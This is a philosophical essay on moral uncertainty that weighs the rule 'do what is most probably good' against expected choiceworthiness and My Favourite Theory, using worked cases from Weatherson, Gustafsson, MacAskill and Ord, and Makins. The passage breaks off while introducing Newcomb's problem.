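# Should an agent that wants to do good do what it thinks is most probably good?

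## The response and the case that tests it

Someone who wants to do good may not know which of the available options is good. They may be unsure about facts, such as whether a medicine will work, or about morality, such as whether the interests of animals make it wrong to eat them. Philosophers call the second kind of doubt moral uncertainty, and they ask what a well-meaning agent should do while it lasts. Theologians debated this question in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while some of their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the problem toward the end of the twentieth century, and interest has grown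 considerably since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000.

An intuitive answer is that if an agent wants to do good and thinks option B is more likely to be good than option A, it should do B. We will call this answer the response. Like the Jesuit rule, it bases the choice on a comparison of probabilities.

### The response as an argument

Written out in full, the response has three premises and a conclusion:

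1. The agent wants to do good.
2. The agent thinks that B is more likely to be good than A or any other option.
3. An agent that wants to do good should make true whichever option it thinks most likely to be good.
4. So the agent should make B true.

The third premise is easy to leave unsaid. But the conclusion does not follow without it, because the conclusion is about what the agent should do and the first two premises describe only what it wants and thinks. Anyone who objects to the response must therefore reject the third premise or show that the second is less clear than it looks.

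Christian Piller comes close to arguing for the third premise. In *Doing What Is Best* (2000), he argues that doing what is best is the right ideal for a rational agent, but that the ideal alone doesn't tell the agent how to act. The agent does have access to its own beliefs, so it can use the advice to do what it believes to be best. An agent that follows this advice can still fail, since its beliefs can be false. Piller replies that a good method need not be infallible, and he rejects the alternative: "It could hardly be right to do what you believe would not be best." An agent that did so would find the best option only by luck. He grants that the advice is trivial, because it leaves open what makes an option best and how to find that option. Its triviality is also why it seems impossible to deny, since utilitarians, egoists and followers of Kant can all accept it while disagreeing about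 what makes an option best.

Piller's agent, however, has an all-or-nothing belief that a certain option is best. The agent in the response has only a probability to go on, and the move from belief to probability needs a separate argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the move as natural but rejects it, because a mistake about one option can be far more serious than a mistake about another. The move starts from the principle that if an agent is sure that it objectively ought to do something, then it subjectively ought to do it. Generalising from certainty to likelihood gives the conclusion that the agent ought to do whatever is most likely to be what it objectively ought to do.

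"Should" has an objective and a subjective sense. In the objective sense, an agent should do what is in fact right, whatever it thinks. In the subjective sense, what it should do depends on how things look to it. Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher who defends the subjective sense for moral as well as factual doubts, holds in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016) that both claims can be true together. The response is about the subjective "should", so pointing out that B might turn out to be bad does not refute it. The subjective "should" can be based on what the agent actually thinks or on what its evidence supports, and these differ when the agent is more confident than its evidence justifies. The response, as stated, goes by what the agent thinks, and a careful defender would probably add that those beliefs should be reasonable.

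### Propositions, credences and the halo

To test the third premise, we need to state it more exactly. Decision theorists often treat beliefs and desires as attitudes to propositions, which are claims that are either true or false. "It will rain tomorrow" and "Hero tells the truth" are both propositions, and a person can believe either one and want it to be true. Hero can make the second one true by telling the truth. An option is a proposition that the agent can make true by acting, and to choose B is to make B true.

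Belief comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 0 is certainty that the proposition is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. Pr(X) stands for the credence in X. A conditional credence, Pr(X|Y), is the credence in X on the supposition that Y, and when Pr(Y) is above zero one finds it by dividing the credence that both are true by the credence in Y:

Pr(X|Y) = Pr(X and Y) / Pr(Y)

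Suppose a commuter gives credence 0.25 to snow tomorrow, and credence 0.2 to both snow and a late bus. Her credence that the bus will be late given snow is 0.2 / 0.25, or 0.8. Her unconditional credence that the bus will be late may be much lower, say 0.3, because she thinks it probably won't snow. She holds both credences today, before she has seen tomorrow's weather. The trouble for the response comes entirely from the difference between these two credences.

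For any proposition A, let A° (read "A-halo") be the proposition that A is good. The symbol comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, points out that Lewis deliberately did not say what being good consists in, so that readers can use whichever account of goodness they prefer. A and A° are different propositions, since Hero's telling the truth could be good even if she never tells it. Pr(A°) is therefore the credence that A is good, across the possibilities in which nobody does A as well as those in which somebody does.

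Last comes a simplification. Assume that everything is either good or bad, that all good things are equally good and all bad things equally bad, and give good things the value 1 and bad things the value 0. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values it might have, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability that the option is good, the sum is

(1 × p) + (0 × (1 − p)) = p

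so the expected value of an option just is the probability that it is good. This holds whichever probability p turns out to be, the plain one or the conditional one. Without the simplification the two quantities differ. Piller illustrates why with a telephone: being certain that a phone works only half the time is not the same as thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly. The first is a degree of quality and the second a degree of belief, and a credence in A° records only the second.

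Nobody thinks that all good acts are equally good, but assuming so helps the response. Every mistake is then equally bad, so the objection in the encyclopedia about unequal mistakes doesn't apply. If the response still runs into difficulty, unequal mistakes can't be the cause.

### Hero's choice

Brian Weatherson, then a philosopher at the University of Michigan, describes such a difficulty in the slides for a 2018 talk, *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*. He returned to the problem in *Desire as Belief and Moral Newcomb Problems*, a talk announced for Melbourne in March 2019. The 2018 slides are brief, and he says he has not worked out some of the details, but the case is clear enough.

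Hero has to choose between A, B and some less attractive options. Observers begin with a credence of 0.5 that A is good and 0.9 that B is good. They know that Hero is an expert on actions of A's type, so if she does A, they will be certain that it is good. They don't consider her an expert on actions of B's type, so if she does B, their credence that it is good will stay at 0.9.

| Option | Credence that it is good | Credence that it is good, given that Hero does it |
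|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In symbols, Pr(A°) = 0.5 and Pr(A°|A) = 1, while Pr(B°) = Pr(B°|B) = 0.9. The credences in A° and B° add up to more than 1, which is consistent because both options may be good.

Weatherson doesn't specify what A and B are. Suppose, for example, that a friend has confided to Hero that he is gambling away his family's savings. Option A is to tell his wife, and option B is to urge him privately to confess. Other options, such as doing nothing, are less attractive. Everybody knows the relevant facts, and the open question is whether it would be right to break the confidence. Hero has broken confidences before, always when it was right to do so, and those who know her trust her judgement on this matter completely. But she knows no more than anyone else about private talks with gamblers.

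The four numbers are consistent with each other. Suppose the observers give credence 0.2 to Hero's doing A. They are certain that A is good if she does it, so this case contributes 0.2 to Pr(A°). Since Pr(A°) is 0.5, the other 0.3 has to come from the case in which she does not do A, which has credence 0.8. Their credence that A is good, given that she does not do it, is therefore 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. In the example, Hero's silence would be some evidence that telling the wife would have been wrong. The observers' credence that Hero will do A also cannot exceed 0.5, because Pr(A°) would then exceed 0.5 too.

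If Hero knows all this about herself and shares the observers' credences, the response seems to imply that she should make B true. She wants to do good, and she thinks B is more likely to be good than A, by 0.9 to 0.5.

Yet there is a good case for A. If Hero does A, everyone will be sure that she has done something good, whereas if she does B, there is a one in ten chance that she has done something bad. Under the simplification, no option could be better than one that is certainly good. Weatherson suggests that someone who goes by moral probabilities should at least hope that she does A. Since Hero also wants things to turn out well, why should she aim at anything other than what that person hopes for?

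A defender of A can say, without rejecting the third premise of the response, that the second premise is ambiguous, and false of Hero on the reading that matters. When Hero compares the options as things she might actually do, A comes out ahead, by 1 to 0.9. On this view, "do what is most likely to be good" is sound advice, and Hero follows it correctly by telling the wife.

But it would be strange for Hero to choose A because her choosing it would be evidence that it is good. An expert would presumably tell the wife because of something the expert saw in the situation. Weatherson remarks that if Hero tells the wife because of Hero's own record as an expert, it is hard to see how she is exercising any expertise. Without that expertise, nothing raises the probability that A is good above 0.5, so there is still a case for B. In his summary of the Melbourne talk, Weatherson concedes that it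 is not obvious which choice is right.

### Moral uncertaintism

The dispute over Hero rests on the assumption that what one should do, in some important sense, depends on the probabilities of moral claims. Sepielli calls this view moral uncertaintism, a term he borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, one of its critics. Weatherson uses the term for stronger positions. In the 2018 slides it means the view that people have an overriding duty to maximise what they reasonably believe is good, and in the 2019 summary it means views on which moral uncertainty should be treated roughly like factual uncertainty. The broader definition is more useful here because it leaves room for uncertaintists who disagree about how the probabilities matter.

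*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) uses two cases to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Carla is baking a cake and thinks the powder she is about to add is probably sweetener but may be arsenic. Her doubt is about a fact, and a chemist could settle it. Martha is deciding what to have for dinner and thinks eating meat is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. She could know everything about the animal, the farm and the kitchen and still be in doubt. Almost everyone agrees that Carla should not add the powder, even if it later proves to be sweetener. An uncertaintist says that Martha's doubt also makes a difference to what she should do. Weatherson disagrees, and holds that if eating meat is in fact permissible, Martha does no wrong by running the risk that it is not.

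A credence in A° can combine the two sorts of doubt, since someone may be unsure whether an act is good partly because she does not know its effects and partly because she does not know how to value them. In the gambling example, the doubt about telling the wife is purely moral, so Hero should be guided by her numbers only if uncertaintism is true.

The response goes further than uncertaintism, so one can accept uncertaintism and reject the response. Sepielli himself doubts that what one subjectively should do can follow from the probabilities of yes-or-no claims, such as the claim that an act is wrong. He wants to know how wrong the act might be and how strong the reasons on the other side might be. But the response does depend on uncertaintism when the agent's doubts are moral, because the third premise fails in those cases if moral probabilities have no bearing on what the agent should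 do.

### What a user of the response has to settle

Anyone who wants to rely on the response therefore has several questions to answer.

1. Should an agent compare only how likely its options are to be good, or also how much good and harm each might do? The simplification hides this question, and ordinary choices bring it back.
2. Which probability counts? The causal rule says to choose the option with the highest Pr(A°), which for Hero is B, and the evidential rule says to choose the option with the highest Pr(A°|A), which for her is A.
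3. Can a rational agent's desire for an option always match its credence that the option is good? David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that it cannot, given standard decision theory.
4. Over what possibilities does an agent spread its credence when some of them differ only in what is good, and how should it revise that credence after hearing a moral argument?
5. What happens to Hero's certainty about A once she starts to use it as a reason for choosing A?
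6. Does wanting to do good involve following moral probabilities in the first place, or only caring about the things that are in fact good?
7. In which choices does the response still give the right answer once these matters are settled?

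## Probability of being good or expected amount of good

So far we have assumed that all good options are equally good and all bad ones equally bad, so an option's expected value was its probability of being good. In most real choices, some good options are better than others and some bad ones are much worse than others, so the option most likely to be good may not have the highest expected value.

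### The stakes objection

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, sets out a simple case. An agent divides its credence between two moral theories, T1 and T2, and finds T1 slightly more plausible. Say its credence is 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2. It can go up or go down, and the options have these values:

| Option | Value if T1 is true (credence 0.6) | Value if T2 is true (credence 0.4) |
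|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

With these credences as the probabilities, the expected values are:

Up: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4

Down: (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 4) = 4

The agent thinks up is probably the better option, but down has the higher expected value. Going up has a 60 per cent chance of gaining one unit (if T1 is true) and a 40 per cent chance of losing three (if T2 is true).

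More generally, suppose one option is better than another by an amount g with probability p, and otherwise worse by an amount l. It has the higher expected value only if

p × g > (1 − p) × l

With g = 1 and l = 3, the agent should be more than 75 per cent confident in T1 before it goes up. Someone who goes up at 60 per cent is in effect treating the possible gain and loss as equal.

The objection is stronger when the possible loss is a moral disaster. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has credence 0.49 that animals of some species have moral standing, and it can do something that would benefit a human very slightly but harm those animals massively. The act is probably permissible, but it seems reckless.

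### Best, or good enough

A defender of the response could object that Gustafsson's case is about which option is more likely to be better, whereas the response is about which is more likely to be good. "Good" might mean "the best available" or "good enough". A case with three options distinguishes these readings. The agent has credence 0.51 in T1 and 0.49 in T2.

| Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 | Probability of being best | Probability of being worth at least 9 | Expected value |
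|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4.9 |

If the agent picks the option most likely to be best, it chooses A. If it picks the option most likely to be good enough, with a threshold of 9, it chooses B, which also has the higher expected value.

B has no chance of being the best option. This makes the case more awkward than Gustafsson's for anyone who wants to choose what is most probably best, because they would never choose B, however they divided their credence between T1 and T2. Frank Jackson made the point in 1991 with the example of a doctor who can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she doesn't know which is which. She should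 prescribe the first drug, although she is certain that one of the others would do better.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, turn Jackson's case into one about moral doubt. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If she gives Anne all of it, Anne will live with a welfare of 50. If she gives Charlotte all of it, Charlotte will live with a welfare of 100. If she splits it, each will live with a welfare of 49. Susan is sure that she should add up welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving everything to Anne produces 50 units of value on either view. Giving everything to Charlotte produces 0 or 100, for an expected value of 50, and splitting produces 49 or 98, for an expected value of 73.5. Susan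 knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but MacAskill and Ord judge that it would be reckless of her to do anything else.

So the response does better if "good" means "good enough". This reading has trouble of its own, however, because a bar records only whether an option clears it, and not by how much it falls short. Consider two further options:

- D is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01.
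- E is worth 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05.

With the bar at 9, D is good enough with probability 0.99 and E with probability 0.95, so by this rule the agent should choose D. But D's expected value is −0.1 and E's is 8.95. The agent would accept a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe to avoid a one in twenty chance of a slightly disappointing outcome. Lowering the bar to 8 happens to give the right answer, since E is then certain to clear it. But to know that it should lower the bar, the agent would have to look at the amounts of good, which the bar was supposed to make unnecessary.

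### An uncertain bar

One repair is to let the bar itself be uncertain. Suppose the agent doesn't know how good an option has to be to count as good, and spreads its credence evenly over every bar from 0 to 10. An outcome worth 9 then clears the bar with probability 0.9, an outcome worth 10 is certain to clear it, and an outcome worth 0 has no chance. In the three-option case the probabilities of clearing the bar are

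A: (0.51 × 1) + (0.49 × 0) = 0.51

B: (0.51 × 0.9) + (0.49 × 0.9) = 0.9

C: (0.51 × 0) + (0.49 × 1) = 0.49

These are the expected values from the table divided by 10. They match because one can replace a bounded utility function with an uncertain target, as Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi showed in *Expected Utility Without Utility* (1996). A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how desirable they are, and it is bounded if the numbers have an upper and a lower limit. Robert Bordley and LiCalzi developed the idea in *Decision Analysis Using Targets Instead of Utility Functions* (2000).

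The proof is short. Rescale the utility function U so that it runs from 0 to 1. Let X be the value of the outcome and G the target, and suppose that learning one would tell the agent nothing about the other. Now choose the probabilities for G so that, for every value x, the probability that G is no higher than x equals U(x). An outcome worth x then reaches the target with probability U(x). Averaging over the possible outcomes gives

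Pr(X ≥ G) = the sum, over all x, of Pr(X = x) × U(x)

and the right-hand side is the expected utility of the option.

A defender of the response can use this result to answer the objection that a probability must ignore amounts. If "good" means reaching a target set in this way, an agent that maximises expected utility also chooses what is most likely to be good.

But the result doesn't help the agent find out how much good its options would do. The probabilities for the target come from the utility function, so the agent must know the amounts of good before it can set the target. Those probabilities also need not match the agent's views about what counts as good. To choose correctly between D and E, for instance, it could spread its credence evenly over every bar from −1,000 to 10. E would then clear the bar with probability 0.999 and D with 0.990. But about 99 per cent of the agent's credence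 would lie on bars below zero, and hardly anyone who asks whether an act is good has such bars in mind. If the agent relied on its real opinions about what is good enough, its probabilities would probably be different, and it would have no reason to expect that using them would stop it choosing D.

The target also can't be the value of the best available option. In Gustafsson's case that value is 5 on T1 and 4 on T2, so both the target and the value of going up would depend on which theory is true, but the proof requires them to be independent of each other. The proof is also restricted to bounded utilities, whereas a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, recognises no highest possible value. Imposing one has drawbacks, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia an agent with bounded utilities becomes extremely averse to risk near the upper limit and eager for risk near the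 lower one.

### The case for ignoring amounts

All these calculations put the values from T1 and the values from T2 on one scale. It is far from obvious that an agent may do this. Moral theories typically don't state how their units compare with those of other theories, and the answer to Gustafsson's case depends on the comparison. Suppose we divide all the values on T2 by four. T2 still ranks the options in the same order, and the differences between them stand in the same proportions, so nothing that T2 implies about morality has changed. But the expected values are now

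Up: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 0.25) = 3.1

Down: (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 1) = 2.8

and up wins. Gustafsson compares the problem to exchanging currencies when nobody has fixed a rate. Total and average utilitarianism are an example. If one unit of average welfare is worth one unit of total welfare, average utilitarianism will count for almost nothing in most choices, and any other rate looks arbitrary. Without a rate, the claim that T2 has more at stake than T1 makes no sense, and the stakes objection never gets started.

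Two rules avoid the problem by using only the agent's credences and each theory's own verdicts.

According to My Favourite Theory, an agent should do what is permitted by the moral theory it finds most probable. Edward Gracely proposed this view in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more elaborate version in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). One attraction is that many people already behave this way. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly, without considering how wrong their actions would be under the theory they find second most probable.

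Under *My Favourite Option*, an agent should do whatever is most probably right, taking into account every theory in which it has some credence. This is the same as doing what is most probably good, if "good" means "right". Ted Lockhart defended a similar principle in 1992.

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option can disagree when there are more than two theories. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.4 to a theory on which A is right, and 0.35 and 0.25 to two theories on which B is right. The agent should do A under My Favourite Theory, but B under My Favourite Option, because B is right with probability 0.6.

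Their main rival is the rule of maximising *expected choiceworthiness*. MacAskill and Ord use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, so that the rule also covers theories on which some reasons are not about good outcomes. An option's expected choiceworthiness is calculated in the same way as expected value above, by multiplying the option's value on each theory by the agent's credence in that theory and adding the results.

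| Rule | Compares amounts across theories? | Gustafsson's case | Three-option case |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | No | Up | A |
| My Favourite Option | No | Up | A |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Yes | Down | B |

### Counting theories

What an agent should do under My Favourite Theory depends on what counts as a single theory. In one of MacAskill and Ord's examples, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and divides her credence equally between them. Each version now has 0.3, so the theory that forbids killing is her favourite and she should refrain, even though she is as confident as before that killing is right.

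Gustafsson and Torpman answer by counting two theories as versions of the same theory only if the agent is certain that it will never face a situation in which they yield different prescriptions. This makes the count less arbitrary but divides credence very finely. In another of MacAskill and Ord's examples, Tracy gives credence 0.02 to utilitarianism and 0.98 to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure how much more they matter, so she gives credence 0.01 to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. All 98 forbid an option that utilitarianism permits. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so under the rule she should choose that option, though she is 98 per cent sure it is wrong.

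Gustafsson replies that the objection must rest on one of two thoughts. The first is that Tracy should avoid what is probably wrong, but this presupposes My Favourite Option, which has problems of its own. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there is a natural way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He also considers the more modest claim that a theory with a minuscule credence shouldn't decide what anyone does, and answers that this is only a weaker form of My Favourite Option. His reply to the second thought is fair, but nobody has supplied the natural grouping, and until someone does, My Favourite Theory gives Tracy bad advice. Someone who accepts expected choiceworthiness can also object to that advice without relying on either thought. If about as much is at stake for prioritarians as for utilitarians, 98 per cent of her credence should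 outweigh 2 per cent. Gustafsson would question the comparison of stakes.

Ties between theories cause smaller problems. Suppose John divides his credence equally between a view on which abortion is permissible and a radical view on which he may sabotage clinics. If he may follow either view at any time, he may sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of the rule prevents this by forbidding him to act on whichever view he violated more recently. It also requires an agent whose favourite theory permits every option to consult its second favourite, and so on. MacAskill and Ord accept that these amendments work, though the rule is then no longer simple.

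### Going round in circles

My Favourite Option doesn't depend on how the agent counts theories, since splitting a theory leaves the total probability of each option's being right unchanged. Its difficulty appears over a series of choices. MacAskill and Ord give the following values to four options on three theories:

| Theory | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
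| T1 (credence 0.33) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T2 (credence 0.33) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| T3 (credence 0.34) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula has chosen A and can switch to B. B is better on T2 and T3, so it is the right choice of the two with probability 0.67, and she switches. Next she can switch from B to C, which is better on T1 and T2, with a combined credence of 0.66, and she does. Finally she can switch from C to A′, which is better on T1 and T3, and she switches again. But A′ is worse than A on all three theories. By doing what was more probably right at each step, Ursula has ended up with an option she is certain is worse than the one she started with. If she is offered another round of similar exchanges, she will end up with something even worse.

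This sequence is a serious problem for the response if "good" means "best of those available", because which option is best can change as the alternatives change. But if whether an option is good doesn't depend on the alternatives, the problem doesn't arise, because Pr(A°), Pr(B°) and Pr(C°) are then three fixed numbers, and three numbers can't each be greater than the next in a circle. If the standard for being good is 3, for example, the probabilities that A, B, C and A′ are good are 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, and Ursula would have no reason to leave A. So a defender of the response should say that an option is good if it reaches a standard, though the response is then open to the objection from D and E.

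### Gustafsson's second thoughts

Gustafsson came to reject My Favourite Theory because of a different sequence, which also defeats My Favourite Option. His argument is especially strong against both rules because he never compares amounts across theories.

An agent begins with credence 0.5 in T1 and 0.5 in T2. It knows that someone has just published a compelling new argument for one of the theories, but not for which one. Whichever theory the argument supports, the agent's credence in that theory will rise to 0.6. The agent will then face one of two choices:

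| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| If the argument supports T1 | 5 on T1, 1 on T2 | 4 on both |
| If the argument supports T2 | 1 on T1, 5 on T2 | 4 on both |

Under both probability rules it should go up in either case, since up is better on the theory it will then find more probable. Now look at this plan from the beginning, and suppose that T1 is true. On that supposition the new argument supports T1 with probability 0.6. (The agent thinks it 50 per cent likely that the argument supports T1 and would then have credence 0.6 in T1, so its credence in both together is 0.3, and dividing by its 0.5 credence in T1 gives 0.6.) The expected value of always going up, if T1 is true, is therefore

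(0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4

while always going down is worth 4. If T2 is true the calculation is the same with the theories exchanged. So the agent is certain, before it reads the argument, that always going up has a worse expected value than always going down, whichever theory is correct. Each comparison is between two plans on a single theory, so the lack of an exchange rate can't excuse it.

One might object to the strange link between the news and the choice the agent faces. Gustafsson removes this link in a second version, where a random event determines which choice the agent faces, independently of the news. One option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the safe option is worth 6 on both. The random event determines which theory gives the first option a value of 7. With the same credences as before, following either probability rule has an expected value of 5.3 on each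 theory, while always choosing the safe option has a value of 6.

The agent could also avoid the problem by making a plan at the start and keeping to it. At that point neither theory permits a plan to always go up, since T1 requires going up only in the first case and T2 only in the second. But the agent would then have to disregard the new moral argument when it came, which is hardly conscientious, and it is hard to see why credences held at the start should govern a later choice.

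Gustafsson extends the objection to rules that use each theory's ranking or rescale its values to a standard range, and concludes that any plausible rule without cross-theory comparisons will have the same problem. His reason is that if the agent can't compare amounts of good across theories, all it can say about the original case is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more probable. It then has no basis for doing anything except following the more probable theory, and if it does that consistently, it will always go up.

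### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The direct argument for expected choiceworthiness is that we should treat moral doubt like other doubt. Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain, and we don't use a separate theory for doubts about biology or mathematics. MacAskill and Ord point out that mathematical truths are necessary, as moral truths are often thought to be, and people can still bet sensibly on them. Someone who hasn't calculated the thousandth digit of π should have credence 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to a dollar for a bet that wins ten dollars if it is.

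They add the case of a diner who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. If factual and moral doubts called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before ordering, which would be bizarre. Weatherson, who thinks that factual and moral doubts differ, would have to accept this consequence or explain it away.

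Maximising expected choiceworthiness can require an agent to make large sacrifices for a moral view it thinks is probably wrong. Take a person who thinks that Peter Singer is probably mistaken about our obligations to the world's poor. MacAskill and Ord suppose that saving a child's life costs about $3,400. They argue that if Singer is right, the reasons for giving are at least ten times as strong as the reasons for keeping the money would be if he is wrong, so a credence of 10 per cent in his view is enough to make giving appropriate. They are less sure that the ratio is as high as a hundred to one, so below 1 per cent it may be appropriate to keep the money. They acknowledge that these estimates are rough.

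#### Comparing theories

The rule needs the comparisons that Gustafsson doubts. MacAskill and Ord reply that some are easy. Singer's view in his article on famine relief differs from common-sense morality only in how much importance he gives to helping distant strangers, so we can use everything else the two views share, such as the wrongness of stealing, to fix a common scale. Similarly, a version of utilitarianism that counts everyone's welfare except Richard Nixon's plainly agrees with ordinary utilitarianism on the value of everybody else's. MacAskill and Ord don't recommend the rule for theories without comparable amounts. Together with Krister Bykvist, they treat such theories separately in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), using methods borrowed from voting that are among those that fail in Gustafsson's sequence.

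A more ambitious proposal is that every moral theory assigns values on one universal scale, which would make the values directly comparable across theories. Gustafsson argues that even if there is such a scale, there could be two versions of utilitarianism that rank everything alike, except that all the differences in value are twice as large in one as in the other. No argument for utilitarianism supports one version over the other, so the agent has no reason to divide its credence between them in any particular way, and its expected values will be as arbitrary as before.

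In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen gives a counterexample to the rule of maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of similar rules. He attributes their failure to the assumption that moral value can be meaningfully compared across theories. Anyone who accepts this explanation should also reject the stakes objection, which relies on the same assumption. But that would not defend the probability rules against Gustafsson's sequence, which doesn't require such comparisons.

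Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined under minimal definitions of a moral theory. He concludes more broadly that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must have pathological results, which would be as bad for the response as for its rival. A supporter of expected choiceworthiness might try to resist by applying the rule only to theories with well-behaved, comparable values, as MacAskill and Ord already do, but would then have to explain what to do about the other theories.

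Gustafsson ends up fairly close to expected choiceworthiness. He still thinks that exchange rates between theories are arbitrary, but an agent that picks one and keeps to it will never follow a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory than another plan it could have followed. Avoiding such plans may require arbitrary comparisons. An agent that divides the values on T2 by four, for example, would go up in his sequence if the new argument supports T1 and down if it supports T2. This plan is worth 4.6 if T1 is true and 2.8 if T2 is true. It favours T1 heavily, perhaps without justification, but on one of the theories it is better than always going down.

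#### Theories with enormous stakes

Sensitivity to stakes also gives influence to theories that the agent hardly believes. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He has credence 0.99 in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.9 units, and 0.01 in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Any positive credence multiplied by an infinite wrong is infinite, so to maximize expected good he should let the ten people die. But Doug should presumably also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, and then the calculation has no result.

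MacAskill and Ord reply that the same problem arises with factual doubt, since nobody should be completely certain that going to church doesn't lead to an infinitely good heaven, and that a solution for factual doubt should also work for moral doubt. They may well be right that the problem isn't special to morality, but the agent still needs a solution before it can use the rule in such cases. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as only ranking actions, without assigning them amounts of value, which would stop those theories from dominating the calculation.

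#### Letting the agent's desires set the values

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes a way of keeping the calculation while changing where its numbers come from. Instead of asking how much value a theory assigns to an option, the agent asks how much it would desire the option on the supposition that the theory is true. If d(A|T) is the strength of that desire, the expected desirability of A is the sum, over all theories T, of

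d(A|T) × Pr(T)

John Broome has made a related proposal that a rational agent desires an option to the degree of its expected goodness. His proposal is connected to Lewis's work on desire and belief. Unlike Broome, Makins lets self-interest and other concerns influence the agent's desires.

He uses the example of a lottery winner choosing between a highly effective malaria charity and her close relatives. On an impartial theory, in which she has credence 0.4, giving to the charity is worth 1,000 and giving to her family 10. On a theory that gives special weight to family, in which she has credence 0.6, the values are 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness of the charity is

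(0.4 × 1,000) + (0.6 × 40) = 424

and that of her family is

(0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 60) = 40

so under the rule she should give to the charity, although she thinks it more likely that she should help her family. Now suppose that even if she were convinced of the impartial theory, she would desire the gift to charity only twice as strongly as the gift to her relatives, say 60 to 30. On the supposition that the other theory is true, her desires are 20 and 60. The expected desirability of the charity is 36 and that of her family is 48, so she should help her family.

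Makins claims three advantages for this method. First, it works for moral codes that don't assign numerical values, such as the Ten Commandments, because a person can suppose that lying is forbidden and consider how much she would then want to tell the truth. Second, it needs no exchange rate between theories, because all the desires belong to one person and differ only in strength. Third, a theory with enormous stakes doesn't have to dominate the calculation, because instrumental rationality, which concerns taking suitable means to one's own ends, doesn't require anyone to care about morality in proportion to the stakes under a theory.

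The last advantage depends on the agent wanting other things besides doing good. Makins thinks that people normally compromise between morality and their other interests, and he criticises MacAskill and Ord's rule for applying only to agents who care about nothing but doing right. The agent in the response wants to do good, and the premise leaves open whether it wants anything else. If it doesn't, its desires may simply follow the stakes on each theory, in which case Doug's problem returns. Makins accepts that theories with enormous stakes can still dominate the choices of an agent with extreme enough desires, and sees nothing wrong with that if the desires are genuine. If the agent does have other interests, it can use his method to satisfy its desires as a whole, but the resulting choice may do less good in expectation than another option would, so the method doesn't yet answer the question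 of what an agent should do in order to do good.

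## Which probability counts, before the choice or given the choice

Expected choiceworthiness and Makins's alternative both weight each moral theory by the agent's present credence in that theory. This works as long as the agent would learn nothing from its choice about which theory is true. But if Hero decides to tell the gambler's wife, her credence that telling is good will rise from 0.5 to 1. Decision theorists have argued for half a century about whether an agent should use its probabilities before the choice or given the choice, usually in cases with money at stake.

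### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced the standard example in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

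| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the predictor did. Yet people who take one box nearly always find a million dollars in it, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

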